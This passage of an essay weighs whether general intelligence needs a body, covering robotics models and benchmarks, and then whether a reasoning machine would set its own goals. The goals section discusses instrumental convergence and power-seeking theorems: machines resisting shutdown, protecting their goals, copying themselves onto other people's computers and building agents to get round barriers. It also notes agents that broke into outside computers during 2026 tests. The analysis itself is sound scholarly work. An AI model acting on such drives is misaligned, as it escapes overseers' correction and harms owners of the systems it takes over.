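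Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied Intelligence*, describe a more literal version of the idea that the body is part of the mind. In 1999, Rolf Pfeifer and Christian Scheier argued that a body's shape, weight distribution and friction directly affect intelligent behaviour. The engineer Tad McGeer had already built a pair of mechanical legs that could walk down a gentle slope by swinging, with no motor or computer. A brain attached to those legs would have less to work out. The idea explains walking well, but it explains much less about algebra.

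Jiang and colleagues call embodiment essential for getting from narrow AI to AGI. But the principles they list are that a system should adapt to a changing environment, learn from experience and let its surroundings shape its behaviour, and a program that defends a computer network could do all of that without a body. They also attribute to Turing's 1948 report the view that machine intelligence must develop through a body, although Turing chose to pursue it without one.

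In *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*, Pothos and Widdows (2025) count embodiment, along with language, invention, complex inference and self-awareness, among the essential ingredients of humanity's greatest accomplishments, such as symphonies and complex scientific theories. They attribute chatbots' remaining limitations to having no body and, apparently, no awareness. OpenAI's proposed Navier–Stokes proof, published a year later, came from a model without a body. If mathematicians accept it, a machine will have achieved at least one accomplishment of this kind without a body of its own.

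### What the passive kittens lacked

In 2005 the psychologist Linda Smith proposed that thinking develops through physical interaction with the world. Infants, for example, learn how objects behave by handling them.

In 1963 Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether kittens could learn to use their eyes without moving themselves around. They kept most of the kittens in darkness until they were 8 to 12 weeks old, then put them in pairs in a striped drum for three hours a day. One kitten wore a harness and could walk. The other rode in a small gondola, which a mechanical linkage moved to copy the walking kitten's movements. Both kittens saw much the same stripes go past, but only the walking kitten caused the change by its own movement.

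The active kittens soon put out their paws when someone lowered them towards a table, blinked at approaching objects and avoided the deep side of a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass over a drop. Their passive partners did not, although they had the same amount of visual experience.

The passive kittens had bodies and used them in the dark between sessions, so this experiment doesn't prove that minds need bodies, though it is often cited as proof. In the light, the kittens lacked a connection between what they did and what they saw. Perhaps they had learned to ignore a view they couldn't influence. They caught up after about two days of moving freely in a lighted room. Held and Hein were testing movement guided by sight, so their results support the fairly narrow conclusion that animals learn to act on what they see by acting and looking.

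A simulation can supply that connection. Engineers often train a virtual four-legged robot to walk by trial and error, then copy the trained neural network into a real robot. If the simulation is accurate enough, the real robot can walk without any physical training.

People with severe paralysis provide a better test of whether a child has to handle objects to learn to think. The Irish writer Christopher Nolan had cerebral palsy from birth and couldn't speak or control his arms and legs. He learned to type with a pointer strapped to his forehead, and in his early twenties won the Whitbread Book of the Year prize. Children with type 2 spinal muscular atrophy, a genetic disease that weakens the muscles, never walk unaided but typically score in the normal range on intelligence tests.

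These cases show that a human mind can develop without walking or grasping, but not that it can develop without a body. Nolan could see, hear and feel, his family responded to him, and he inherited a brain from ancestors who had used their hands.

### The argument from animals

*NeuroAI and Beyond* (Fellous, Cauwenberghs and colleagues, 2026), written after an August 2025 workshop on neuroscience and AI, hypothesises that a generally intelligent agent needs a body, though a body may not be enough. It argues that humans and animals are the only intelligent agents everyone accepts as such, and that all of them have bodies. It also sees an evolutionary continuity between human behaviour and the complex behaviour of octopuses, dolphins and chimpanzees.

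But all those agents also consist of cells and need oxygen, and few people would call either a requirement for intelligence. *What General Intelligence Requires* describes human intelligence as a sample of one, and warns against confusing what humans happen to have with what any general mind would need. Animals add less evidence than they seem to, because the last common ancestor of humans and octopuses, which lived more than 500 million years ago, already had a body, so evolution provides no test of intelligence without one.

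Part of the argument also depends on how it defines intelligence. Fellous and colleagues suggest that we could understand intelligence broadly, as adaptive behaviour that lets an organism learn, survive and reproduce. Living things need bodies to do that, so this definition nearly guarantees the conclusion that intelligence needs a body. It would also make the last step in the popular story, that an intelligent machine would copy itself, true by definition.

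The hypothesis doesn't imply that anyone has to build a robot, because an embodied system can be "physical, biological, or simulated". It needs sensors, ways to act, feedback from its environment and an identity that persists through time, so a simulated creature could qualify. This broad definition makes the hypothesis weaker but more plausible, since a general machine may well have to act and keep learning from the results.

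Fellous and colleagues accept that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that embodiment may be the key to the "actual" kind. If a system with the simulated kind could do the same work as one with the actual kind, it would already be an AGI.

### A child's eyes and a model's reading

Yann LeCun argues that text contains too little information to produce human-level intelligence. To support this, he estimates how much data a four-year-old has received through the eyes. A child of that age has been awake for about 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. If the optic nerves carry about 2 million bytes a second, the total is about 1.15 × 10^14 bytes.

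A large language model might train on 30 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At about three bytes each, that is 0.9 × 10^14 bytes. The child has therefore taken in roughly as much data by sight in four years as the model has from a large part of the public internet.

The comparison depends heavily on its assumptions. In an earlier version, LeCun assumed ten times as much data per second from the eyes and a smaller body of text, which put the child about 50 times ahead. Counting bytes also gives an hour of staring at a ceiling the same weight as an hour of watching someone cook. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can discover how the world works only if the data have regular patterns.

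Even if the estimate is right, it only supports a need for visual data, which a camera can supply. People upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, so 16,000 hours arrive in about half an hour. Children blind from birth receive none of LeCun's visual data and still grow up generally intelligent. Touch and hearing clearly make up for a lot, so the number of bytes matters less than what the learner can get out of them.

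### Starting with insects

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, thought that building bodies first was the practical route. Most mobile robots of the early 1980s used their sensors to build a map, planned a route on it and only then moved. They were slow, and the plan failed if somebody moved a chair. Brooks instead gave his robots several layers of control, each with its own connection from sensors to wheels. His first robot of this kind, Allen, had three:

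1. The lowest layer steered away from anything nearby and stopped the robot if something was directly in front.
2. The middle layer chose a new random direction every ten seconds or so.
3. The top layer looked for distant open space and headed there.

All three layers ran at the same time. A higher layer could override some of the signals in the layer below, but the lower layer kept working. Suppose the top layer is sending the robot towards a doorway when somebody steps into its path. The lowest layer steers the robot around the person, without needing a map of the room or a concept of a person. The top layer then corrects the course. If the top layer breaks down, the robot still wanders without hitting the furniture.

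Brooks based this starting point on evolution, which took billions of years to produce animals that could move around and respond to their surroundings, but comparatively little time to add language and expert knowledge. He inferred that reasoning must be fairly simple once an animal can survive in the world.

Brooks's layers worked well for moving around, and he co-founded iRobot, which has sold millions of robotic vacuum cleaners. But adding more layers didn't produce a robot that could discuss a novel. Programs without bodies became fluent in language first, which is strong evidence against starting with movement and adding layers as the practical route to general ability.

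Moravec's paradox describes the same imbalance. In 1988, computers played good draughts but couldn't see or move as well as a one-year-old. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued that evolution has been refining sight and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so people don't notice how much work their brains do to see and move. He thought abstract thought seems hard partly because it evolved recently and people aren't yet very good at it.

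The paradox supports the case for a body less than people sometimes suppose. It suggests that physical skill is difficult to build, which is a reason to expect reasoning machines before capable robots. It also has exceptions, since many abstract problems are also hard for machines. In December 2025 the robotics company Physical Intelligence reported that its latest model had solved a series of very difficult manipulation tasks after extra training on them. The bigger difficulty now is getting a robot to do something it hasn't practised.

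### How a robot turns an instruction into movement

The robots that come closest use vision-language-action models, neural networks that take in camera images and an instruction and produce movements. π0.7, which Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026, has two main parts. According to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*, it combines Gemma3, a Google language model with 4 billion parameters, with an "action expert" of 860 million parameters. Models of this kind work roughly as follows:

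1. The robot's cameras take pictures. Software divides them into small patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers, then does the same with the words of an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink".
2. The language model processes these lists together. Because of its earlier training on pictures and text, it can connect the word "cup" with the patches that show one.
3. The action expert uses the result to generate the next short stretch of movement. It typically starts with random numbers and adjusts them over several passes until they describe a plausible motion.
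4. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures and the cycle repeats. If the cup has rolled away, the next pictures show where it went.

A robot with two arms might need, for each arm, three numbers for the hand's position, three for its angle and one for its grip. If the robot updates its movements 50 times a second, the action expert has to produce 700 numbers a second. Some other models have no separate action expert and instead write robot commands, which *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as a special kind of language.

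Much of the training data comes from people who steer robots by remote control. Training adjusts the network until it moves a robot much as they did. π0.7 also learns from videos of people, from other kinds of robot and from clumsy attempts by earlier models. Physical Intelligence labels these attempts by speed and quality, so the model can learn from bad ones without imitating them.

Robots usually need a planner for longer tasks. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind system in which one model monitors the room, chooses the next step and checks whether the last one succeeded, while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. Together they can carry out tasks that last several minutes and involve hundreds of decisions.

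### New objects, new movements and new homes

Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) shows which kinds of novelty are hardest for robots. The scores below give partial credit for unfinished tasks, and a score of 1 means the robot completed everything.

| What differs from training | Progress score |
|---|---|
| Nothing important | 0.83 |
| How the scene looks | 0.81 |
| The instruction | 0.76 |
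| The task | 0.70 |
| The movements required | 0.54 |

A new background hardly affected the robot, but having to move differently cost it about a third of its score.

Newer models handle unfamiliar objects fairly well in simple tasks. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) tested a model called VLAct on taking an object out of a pot and putting one in a cup, using eggs, peppers, garlic or cubes instead of the objects from its training. VLAct succeeded 90% of the time in both tasks, while a similar model without its extra pre-training succeeded 73% and 65% of the time, respectively. With ten attempts per object, the cup scores represent 18 and 13 successes out of 20, so the exact gap is uncertain.

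Simulation has also helped, but only modestly so far. *VLaRL* (2026) leaves a trained robot model unchanged and adds a small network, trained in simulation, that corrects its movements. On real robots, success at pushing blocks of unfamiliar shapes rose from 16 in 40 attempts to 23. Success at stacking cups of unfamiliar colours rose from 22 to 25, a gain that could easily be due to chance.

New tasks are much harder. *Embodied Interpretability* (2026) reports that π0.5, Physical Intelligence's 2025 model, averaged only 24% on tasks that weren't in its training. Even on familiar tasks it was inconsistent, taking meat off a grill every time but never getting an object onto a square peg. It managed to close a microwave it hadn't practised on but failed to close a laptop lid.

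The highest success rate was recorded in a setting that hardly changes. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) reports on a trial of Gemini Robotics 2.5, which Google DeepMind announced in November. A humanoid robot in two Mercedes-Benz factories took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them in trays in the order each car needed. It succeeded 96% of the time, by the company's own count. In the laboratory, the model's success rates were 30% to 100% higher than its predecessors', depending on the task. A 100% increase could be from 45% to 90% or from 5% to 10%.

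DeepMind's Kanishka Rao said closing the remaining 4% gap would be difficult, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Carolina Parada, who leads the company's robotics work, said developers have to choose between maximum accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many different tasks. The factory result is therefore weak evidence of how the same robot would perform in a home.

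Homes are difficult for robots because no two have the same objects in the same places. Physical Intelligence's *π0.5* (2025) calls this kind of generalisation the biggest challenge in robotics, ahead of agility and dexterity. Its successor, *π0.7* (2026), reports some progress. Researchers asked a robot to put a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task they had never demonstrated to it. After a few false starts, it did only part of the job. It did much better when a person talked it through each step. The researchers then trained a planner on those spoken instructions, and the robot could do the job without a person instructing it.

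### What robots get from models without bodies

π0.7's developers found only two episodes involving an air fryer in their own recordings, both of a robot closing one, and some data in a public collection. They think the model's knowledge of air fryers probably came partly from robot data and partly from the pictures and text used to train the underlying model. *Qwen-VLA* (2026) offers a similar explanation for how a robot could pick up sunglasses, a plush doll and a toy duck, none of which appeared in its object-handling training. Google DeepMind likewise says its first Gemini Robotics model used Gemini's understanding of the world to handle new situations.

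Engineers started with a model trained on pictures and text and gave it a body only afterwards. Its knowledge of instructions and of objects such as ducks and air fryers carried over. This counts against the claim that general knowledge has to begin with physical experience, although the people who took the pictures and wrote the text had bodies.

For physical skill, however, the claim that learning needs a body still looks roughly right. Gemini Robotics 1.5 did worst when it needed new movements, which pictures and text teach least about. No robot has yet learned to tie a knot from reading without practice by that robot or another.

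But a model can learn a skill from one robot's practice and use it in another robot's body. Physical Intelligence put π0.7 in control of a pair of heavy industrial arms that had never folded laundry. The model had been trained on data from a much smaller robot doing the task, and the arms had to move quite differently, yet they folded T-shirts consistently. They succeeded as often as human operators who were using the arms for the first time but had an average of 375 hours' experience steering robots. Parada says DeepMind's on-device model can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

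These experiments mostly test whether general knowledge makes robots better. To show that bodies are the practical route to general intelligence, researchers would have to find that training a model on robot data makes it better at planning a budget or understanding a novel. A smaller benefit seems more likely, such as better judgement about whether a shelf will hold.

### The coffee test

Steve Wozniak, the co-founder of Apple, once doubted that a robot could ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee. AI researchers turned his remark into a test. The robot has to find the kitchen, the machine, the coffee and a mug, work out how the machine operates, add water and press the right buttons. Chollet uses this task as an example of broad generalisation.

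Robots can now do many of the steps. π0.7 makes espresso about as well as a model that had specialised in it, but it had learned from recordings of espresso making, so this is closer to using a familiar machine than to making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen. Its attempt to use the air fryer is better evidence of how it handles new appliances, and it needed coaching to do that. DeepMind's humanoid can walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it on a low shelf, though Parada says it still needs to get faster.

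Robots are still much better at some fine handling tasks than others. Dutchcowboys' *Gemini Robotics 2* reports that DeepMind's July model succeeded 92% of the time when unscrewing something from a lamp holder, but only 36% when screwing it in.

Small failure rates also compound. If making coffee takes ten steps and a robot gets each one right 90% of the time, it will finish without a mistake in about 35% of houses (0.9^10 ≈ 0.35). At 96% per step, it will do so in about 66%. Robots that notice and correct their mistakes will do better than this, but some mistakes, such as dropping a mug, are hard to correct. A robot may well pass in a few chosen kitchens soon, if one hasn't already. Passing reliably in house after house, without coaching or practice on the machine, looks considerably further off.

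The coffee test is a poor test of general intelligence, though it works well for household robots. A chatbot that can see through a guest's phone camera might already be able to talk the guest through making the coffee, which takes most of the knowledge but none of the hand skills. Christopher Nolan could not have passed the test, yet he wrote a prize-winning book using a pointer attached to his forehead.

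## Whether a reasoning machine would set goals of its own

Christopher Nolan wrote a book without having to be told to, but robots and chatbots mostly work on tasks that people give them. In the popular story, a machine that can reason will start wanting things, such as to explore, improve itself and multiply. Reasoning helps a machine plan how to reach a goal, so it isn't obvious where the goal would come from.

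### Steps, subgoals and final goals

A "self-directed" agent might choose its own steps, subgoals or final goals. Suppose somebody asks an agent to earn $1,000 by Friday, much as in Ma and Narayanan's thought experiment. The agent chooses a step when it decides to test a program before sending it to a customer. It chooses a subgoal when it decides to sell code fixes, which nobody had mentioned. It would choose a final goal if it abandoned the task to study beetles for their own sake.

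Current agents choose their own steps and often their own subgoals, but there is no clear case of an agent choosing a final goal for itself. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Large language models for artificial general intelligence (AGI)*, describe language models that split a task into subgoals and revise them as circumstances change. They call this "mission-awareness" because the models pursue a particular task, not an overarching goal of their own. Agents have since become much better at long tasks, but the description still fits. Their final goals come from instructions and from training, which can also leave them with tendencies that nobody intended.

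People sometimes choose what to value for its own sake. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gives the example of someone who decides to have a child and expects to value that child for its own sake later, though they don't particularly value it yet. But this person decides based on things they already value, such as the experience of being a parent. A machine would also need an existing goal to guide its choice of a new one, so reasoning can't be the only source of its goals.

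Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. A brilliant machine's only goal might be to count the grains of sand on one island. He warns against assuming that a superintelligence would have scientific curiosity. If he is right, a machine will explore only if its designers reward curiosity directly or if exploring helps it achieve another goal.

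### Why a chess robot might copy itself

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro thought that almost any goal would give a capable machine reasons to do such things. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, described several "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His main example, in *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), is a robot whose only goal is to play chess:

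- If somebody switches the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has a reason to prevent that.
- A better algorithm would improve all its later games, so it has a reason to improve itself.
- If somebody gave it a different goal, it would stop pursuing chess, so it has a reason to protect the goal it has.
- More computing power and money would help it play better, so it has a reason to acquire them.

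Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds an explanation of why such a machine would copy itself. With copies running in many places, losing one matters less, and together they may achieve more than a single system could. Each copy would still protect itself, because it can be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the others'.

The robot needn't fear death or long for offspring. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" for this reason. He points out that most adults file a tax return because it saves them trouble with their other goals, and nobody says they have a drive to do it.

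In his version of the argument, the "instrumental convergence thesis", Bostrom lists five things that would help with a wide range of final goals: survival, keeping the same goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He adds that many kinds of information are useful. This gives the popular story the motives it lacked, since a machine could explore to get information, improve its technology to work more efficiently and copy itself to survive.

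But Bostrom also lists exceptions. An agent with reliable advisers may not need to be cleverer. Even a brain can stop being useful: once the larva of the sea squirt has attached itself for good to a suitable rock, it digests part of its own. New technology can use more resources than it saves. A program that can duplicate itself may have no reason to preserve any particular copy, provided that something keeps working towards its goal.

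The machine also has to understand its situation. Deep Blue's goal applied only to positions on a chessboard. The program had no way to represent its own power supply, let alone defend it, and getting better at chess would not have changed that. Omohundro's argument applies better to a general agent that knows it runs on a computer that people can turn off.

Whether an agent would gather resources or improve itself also depends on the details of its goal. The philosopher Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, imagines an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its mind would delay the milk. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as doing so doesn't interfere with anything else it cares about. Even an agent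 with a modest goal may therefore keep acquiring resources unless it has a reason to stop.

### What the power-seeking theorems prove

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) formalizes part of this argument mathematically. In a small example of the basic idea, an agent faces two doors. The left door leads to one room, and the right door leads to a hall with three rooms. The agent will end up in one of the four rooms and stay there. We don't know what it values, so we draw a value for each room independently from the same continuous distribution.

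Each of the four rooms is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are behind the right door, so an agent that always heads for the best room will go right three times out of four. It does so because the right door leads to more of the rooms it might want, not because it values having options.

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and measure it roughly by how well an agent could do on average across them. If the room values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the single room is worth 0.5 on average and the best of the three is worth 0.75, so going right gives the agent more power.

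The theorems don't depend on drawing values at random. Any four different values can be assigned to the rooms in 24 ways, and the highest value is behind the right door in 18 of them. The general proof works by pairing the assignments. Whenever the single room on the left is the best, swapping its value with that of a room on the right makes the right door the better choice. The left door therefore can't be the better choice in more assignments than the right door. More complicated environments give a similar result if the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one.

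Shutdown is like the room on the left because nothing else can happen afterwards. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost catches the player, but a player who survives can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Turner and colleagues prove that for most goals in this game, it is best to avoid immediate death, even though most of those goals have nothing to do with the usual score.

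This result has limits. It assumes perfect decision-makers in finite environments. The part about shutdown also assumes an agent that cares about its average reward over an unlimited future. An agent that cared only about the next moment would have no reason to prefer the hall to the single room. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves similar results without assuming perfection. Its results cover a wide range of ways of making decisions, provided that changing the agent's goal can redirect it towards different outcomes.

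Seeking "power" in these theorems also includes harmless behaviour, such as not breaking a vase that may still be useful. Turner and colleagues admit that they don't yet formally understand when seeking power would take it away from others. The theorems give reason to expect a machine to copy itself only where having copies opens up more options.

### Random goals and trained goals

Developers don't choose an agent's goals at random. If they successfully train it to seek the room on the left, it will go left, no matter how many rooms are on the right. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good goal, but reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking.

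Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, also objects to the inference that an agent will do something because it would help the agent reach its goals. Money would help him with many of his goals, he says, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Robbing a bank is also far less extreme than seeking permanent control over humanity. An argument for catastrophe would have to show that machines will want power to that extreme and care very little about the harm.

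Training can give a system the wrong goal. In one experiment that Thorstad discusses, an agent learned to open chests with keys but also came to value the keys themselves. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad replies that this was a very simple system, and that modern language models understand much better what people mean. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up cancer research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

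Thorstad is right that hoarding keys in a game is very weak evidence that a machine would seek world domination. But a model's answers about a hypothetical plan are also weak evidence of how it would act, because a model that can explain why something is wrong may still do it while working on a task. In several incidents that AI companies disclosed in 2026, agents broke into outside computers during tests, so training doesn't yet reliably prevent harmful subgoals.

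Gallow makes a different objection. He grants for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent called Sia has random desires, but still finds much less convergence than Bostrom does. Given any two specific courses of action, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one, though she does have three biases.

The first bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. This may make Sia less likely to improve herself, since she can't be sure what she will choose once she is cleverer.

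Sia is also biased towards choices that leave her more choices later. Suppose she can take today's prize or wait for tomorrow's, and taking any prize ends the game. She will probably wait, because today's prize is unlikely to beat all the later ones. With four prizes, the chance that a later one is better is again 3/4.

But an option that leaves more choices open can also be more dangerous. In Gallow's example, Sia can either take a safe option that ends the game or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More of the possible plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia picks a plan at the start and sticks to it, she will probably pull the trigger, all else being equal.

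Sia's last bias is towards keeping her desires, which Gallow considers the most plausible item on Bostrom's list. Suppose she can either keep her present desires and then choose between outcomes *a* and *b*, or adopt new desires that will make her choose *a*. Since she may also care about the change itself, the three possible results are keeping her desires and getting *a*, keeping them and getting *b*, and changing them and getting *a*. If the values she assigns to these results are independent draws from the same distribution, the probability that the best result is one where she keeps her desires is 2/3.

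*A timing problem for instrumental convergence* disputes even this bias. It argues that an agent that abandons a goal hasn't failed to do what its goals require, since it no longer has that goal. That seems right once the agent has abandoned the goal. But an agent that plans ahead can see that abandoning its present goal would make that goal less likely to be achieved, and may keep it for that reason.

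Gallow's even odds between specific plans also don't mean that Sia's best plan is equally likely to need better technology or not. If better technology makes a thousand new plans possible, any one of them may be no more likely to appeal to Sia than a given plan without it. But the best plan overall is still more likely to be among the thousand, just as the best room is more likely to be among the three. Gallow told a commenter that Sia's dislike of unpredictability would have the opposite effect, and that he had "no idea which of these biases will win out".

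He also reasonably asks critics who reject his use of random desires to say what distribution they have in mind when they call power-seeking "likely". For real systems, the answer depends on which goals training produces, and experiments are a better way to learn that than theorems about every possible goal.

### Copying without wanting to

A machine could also come to preserve and copy itself through selection, even if it had no goals and nobody designed it to spread. Suppose there are 1,000 programs, and one has a fault that makes it and each of its copies produce another copy every week. After 10 weeks there are 1,024 copies of the faulty program and 999 other programs. After 20 weeks there are over a million copies, which make up 99.9% of the total.

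If copying sometimes introduces changes that later copies inherit, selection can also shape behaviour. Versions that are harder to find or delete will last longer and leave more copies. Eventually the survivors might act as if they were trying to stay alive. An agent that makes backups to serve its goal will stop when more backups no longer help, but selection continues until the copies run out of computers or somebody removes them.

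Copying could arise this way, but that doesn't support the popular story in which copying follows from thought, since the faulty program doesn't think. Selection also needs a program that can already copy itself, and whether current AI systems can do that is a separate question.

At present, people decide which AI models to copy. A company runs more copies of a model that customers like and retires one that they don't, so selection favours models that seem useful. This is a little like the breeding of dogs, which spread around the world largely because people wanted them. Selection by customers could still favour a model that flatters users over one that tells them the truth.

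### Drives from evolution and from having a body

The psychologist Steven Pinker and the computer scientist Yann LeCun argue that people who expect machines to seek survival and dominance are confusing intelligence with drives that evolution produced. Our ancestors left more descendants if they stayed alive and, in many cases, if they rose in rank. A machine with a different origin needn't have either drive, however intelligent it is.

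Bostrom agrees with much of this. He would expect an intelligent alien to care about food, injury and reproduction because it would have evolved, while an artificial mind needn't care about any of them. But he thinks an artificial mind could still protect itself as a means to some other goal. The evolutionary objection is therefore a good reason to doubt that a machine would feel an urge to multiply, but it doesn't answer the argument about the chess robot, which has no such urge.

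How well developers can prevent these subgoals remains in dispute. Omohundro's definition of a drive allows that designers might counteract it, but he doubted that simple barriers would work, because an intelligent machine would treat them as problems to solve. For instance, a machine designed to avoid changing its own code might build another agent to make the changes. This is a reason to give a machine better goals and not just more barriers, though it assumes that the machine's goals favor the change strongly enough for it to look for a workaround.

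Language models also complicate the evolutionary objection, because they learn from the writing of people, who evolved. That writing is full of characters who fear death and want power. A model could imitate these characters without having their drives, and the imitation could still have consequences if the model controlled real tools.

Another view ties goals to having a body. Mumuni and Mumuni say that embodiment is the foundation for intrinsic goals, and that an embodied AI necessarily has agency. They also think a fully autonomous machine needs an overarching goal that ranks above its users' instructions. Ma and Narayanan discuss related theories that connect intelligence with a living body's efforts to maintain itself. On such a view, a program on a server would have no goals of its own, because nothing is at stake for it.

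Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is just one difficult, long-lasting goal, and that a sufficiently complex digital goal could demand as much intelligence. This is a better reply to the claim about intelligence than to the claim about whether the goal is the machine's own. But having a body doesn't settle that either. Engineers program robotic vacuum cleaners, for example, to return to their chargers when their batteries run low.

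Defenders of the view could say that the vacuum cleaner doesn't count because it can't repair itself or make its own parts, as an organism does. A machine that did both might have a better claim to goals of its own. But a program can copy itself without meeting that standard. If somebody tells it to keep a service running no matter what, it may put copies of itself on other people's computers, and the owners will have the same problem whether or not the goal was its own.

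## How a machine explores an unfamiliar world

A machine doesn't need goals of its own to explore. Anyone who asks a robot to make coffee in a strange house has already given it a reason to open the cupboards. Exploration of this kind is a loop:

1. The machine acts, for example by pressing a button or opening a door.
2. It observes what changed.
3. It updates its world model, an internal representation that predicts how the surroundings will change, including in response to its own actions.
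4. It chooses the next action, preferably one whose result will tell it something useful.

A good choice in the last step can save effort. Suppose one of eight switches opens a door, and the machine can flip several at once. If it tries them one at a time, it needs about 4.4 tries on average to identify the right one. If it flips half of the remaining switches together each time and checks whether the door opens, it always needs exactly three.

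A robot that explores for a task stops when it knows enough, so it has no reason to look in the attic once it has found the coffee. The machine in the popular story is more curious and would look there anyway. Researchers can build something like that with intrinsic motivation, a reward that a learner gives itself for novelty or learning, apart from any assigned task.

### Curiosity and the noisy screen

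The simplest curiosity reward pays the agent for being wrong. Before each action, its world model predicts the next state, and the reward is the squared difference between the prediction and what the agent then observes:

r = (predicted state − observed state)²

If many numbers describe the state, the program adds up the squared differences. The agent seeks out whatever it can't predict, gathers data there and improves its model. The reward then falls toward zero, and the agent moves on.

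In 2018 Yuri Burda and colleagues trained agents on 54 games and other simulated environments, rewarding them for encountering things they could not predict and giving them no access to the score. Many of the agents made good progress even so, and one discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. An agent rewarded this way learns to avoid dying because death usually sends it back to the start, which it can already predict.

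It fails badly when something is unpredictable but the agent can learn nothing from it. For example, an agent might watch a screen of 100 pixels, each of which turns black (0) or white (1) at random. The best prediction for every pixel is 0.5, which is always wrong by 0.5, so the total squared error stays at 100 × 0.25 = 25 however long the agent watches. A lever next to the screen always moves a block to position 8. The agent first predicts position 4, and each pull halves its error.

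| Pull or look | Predicted position of block | Error for lever | Error for screen | Fall in error for lever | Fall in error for screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 16 | 25 | – | – |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 25 | 12 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 1 | 25 | 3 | 0 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 0.25 | 25 | 0.75 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for its prediction errors prefers the screen from the start, and this preference grows as it comes to understand the lever. Burda and colleagues demonstrated the problem by putting a television in a maze and letting the agent change the channel. With the television there, the agent learned to reach the end of the maze much more slowly.

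In 1991 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding the fall in error instead, which researchers now call learning progress. In the table, the rewards for the lever are then 12, 3 and 0.75, while the screen gives none. When the agent's predictions about the lever are barely improving, it looks for something else it can get better at predicting. Pierre-Yves Oudeyer and colleagues later tried this on a robot dog with some toys on a play mat. The robot concentrated on one kind of activity until its predictions stopped improving, then switched to another.

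Learning progress is hard to measure because an agent's errors fluctuate, so the agent has to average them over many attempts or it will mistake a lucky streak for learning. An agent that seeks learning progress may also give up on things that are only too hard for now. At first, a beginner makes no more progress on a page of Chinese than on the random screen, even though they could learn to read the Chinese with years of study.

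Even a curious agent gets its curiosity from whoever designed it. Schmidhuber's agent chooses whether to pull the lever, but a programmer made it value learning.

### ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions

The best test of exploration in current general-purpose models is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Each of its games shows the agent a 64 × 64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the agent can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells it what the keys do or how to win, and the games contain no words, numbers or familiar pictures as hints.

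The first level is deliberately easy, and later ones combine its mechanics with new ones. Nothing happens between moves, so quick reflexes don't help. Random play wins the first level of one game about once in 355 attempts, but the designers required that a million random moves not be enough to win any later level.

ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered keeping it only if at least two of them finished every level. So each game can be solved by some people on first sight, but a typical person wouldn't necessarily finish all the games.

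The score follows Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills, with the number of actions as the cost. For each level that the agent completes, the testers calculate:

level score = (human actions ÷ agent's actions)²

The human action count comes from roughly the middle performer among the people who completed the level. An agent that needs 20 actions where that person needed 10 gets 25%. Later levels count for more, so in a five-level game the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the fifth has a weight of 5/15.

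Suppose an agent matches the human on the first level, takes twice as many actions on the second and four times as many on the third, and then gets stuck. Its level scores are 100%, 25% and 6.25%. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 0.0625) ÷ 15, or about 11%, although it finished three of the five levels. The testers limit the credit for beating people and stop an agent that uses five times as many actions as the human.

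ARC Prize lists goal-setting as one of the four abilities it tests, alongside exploration, modelling and planning, but it tests goal-setting only in a limited sense. The testers tell the model in the standard prompt that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. The model then has to work out what counts as winning and find the subgoals.

### How the scores rose, and why the harness matters

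When ARC Prize released the benchmark in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. By 24 July, Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.16%, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). In September, GPT-6 Astra received two scores, which ARC Prize explains in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Month (2026) | Model | Score on hidden games | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
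| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Minimal interface |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | High reasoning effort, the only setting tested |
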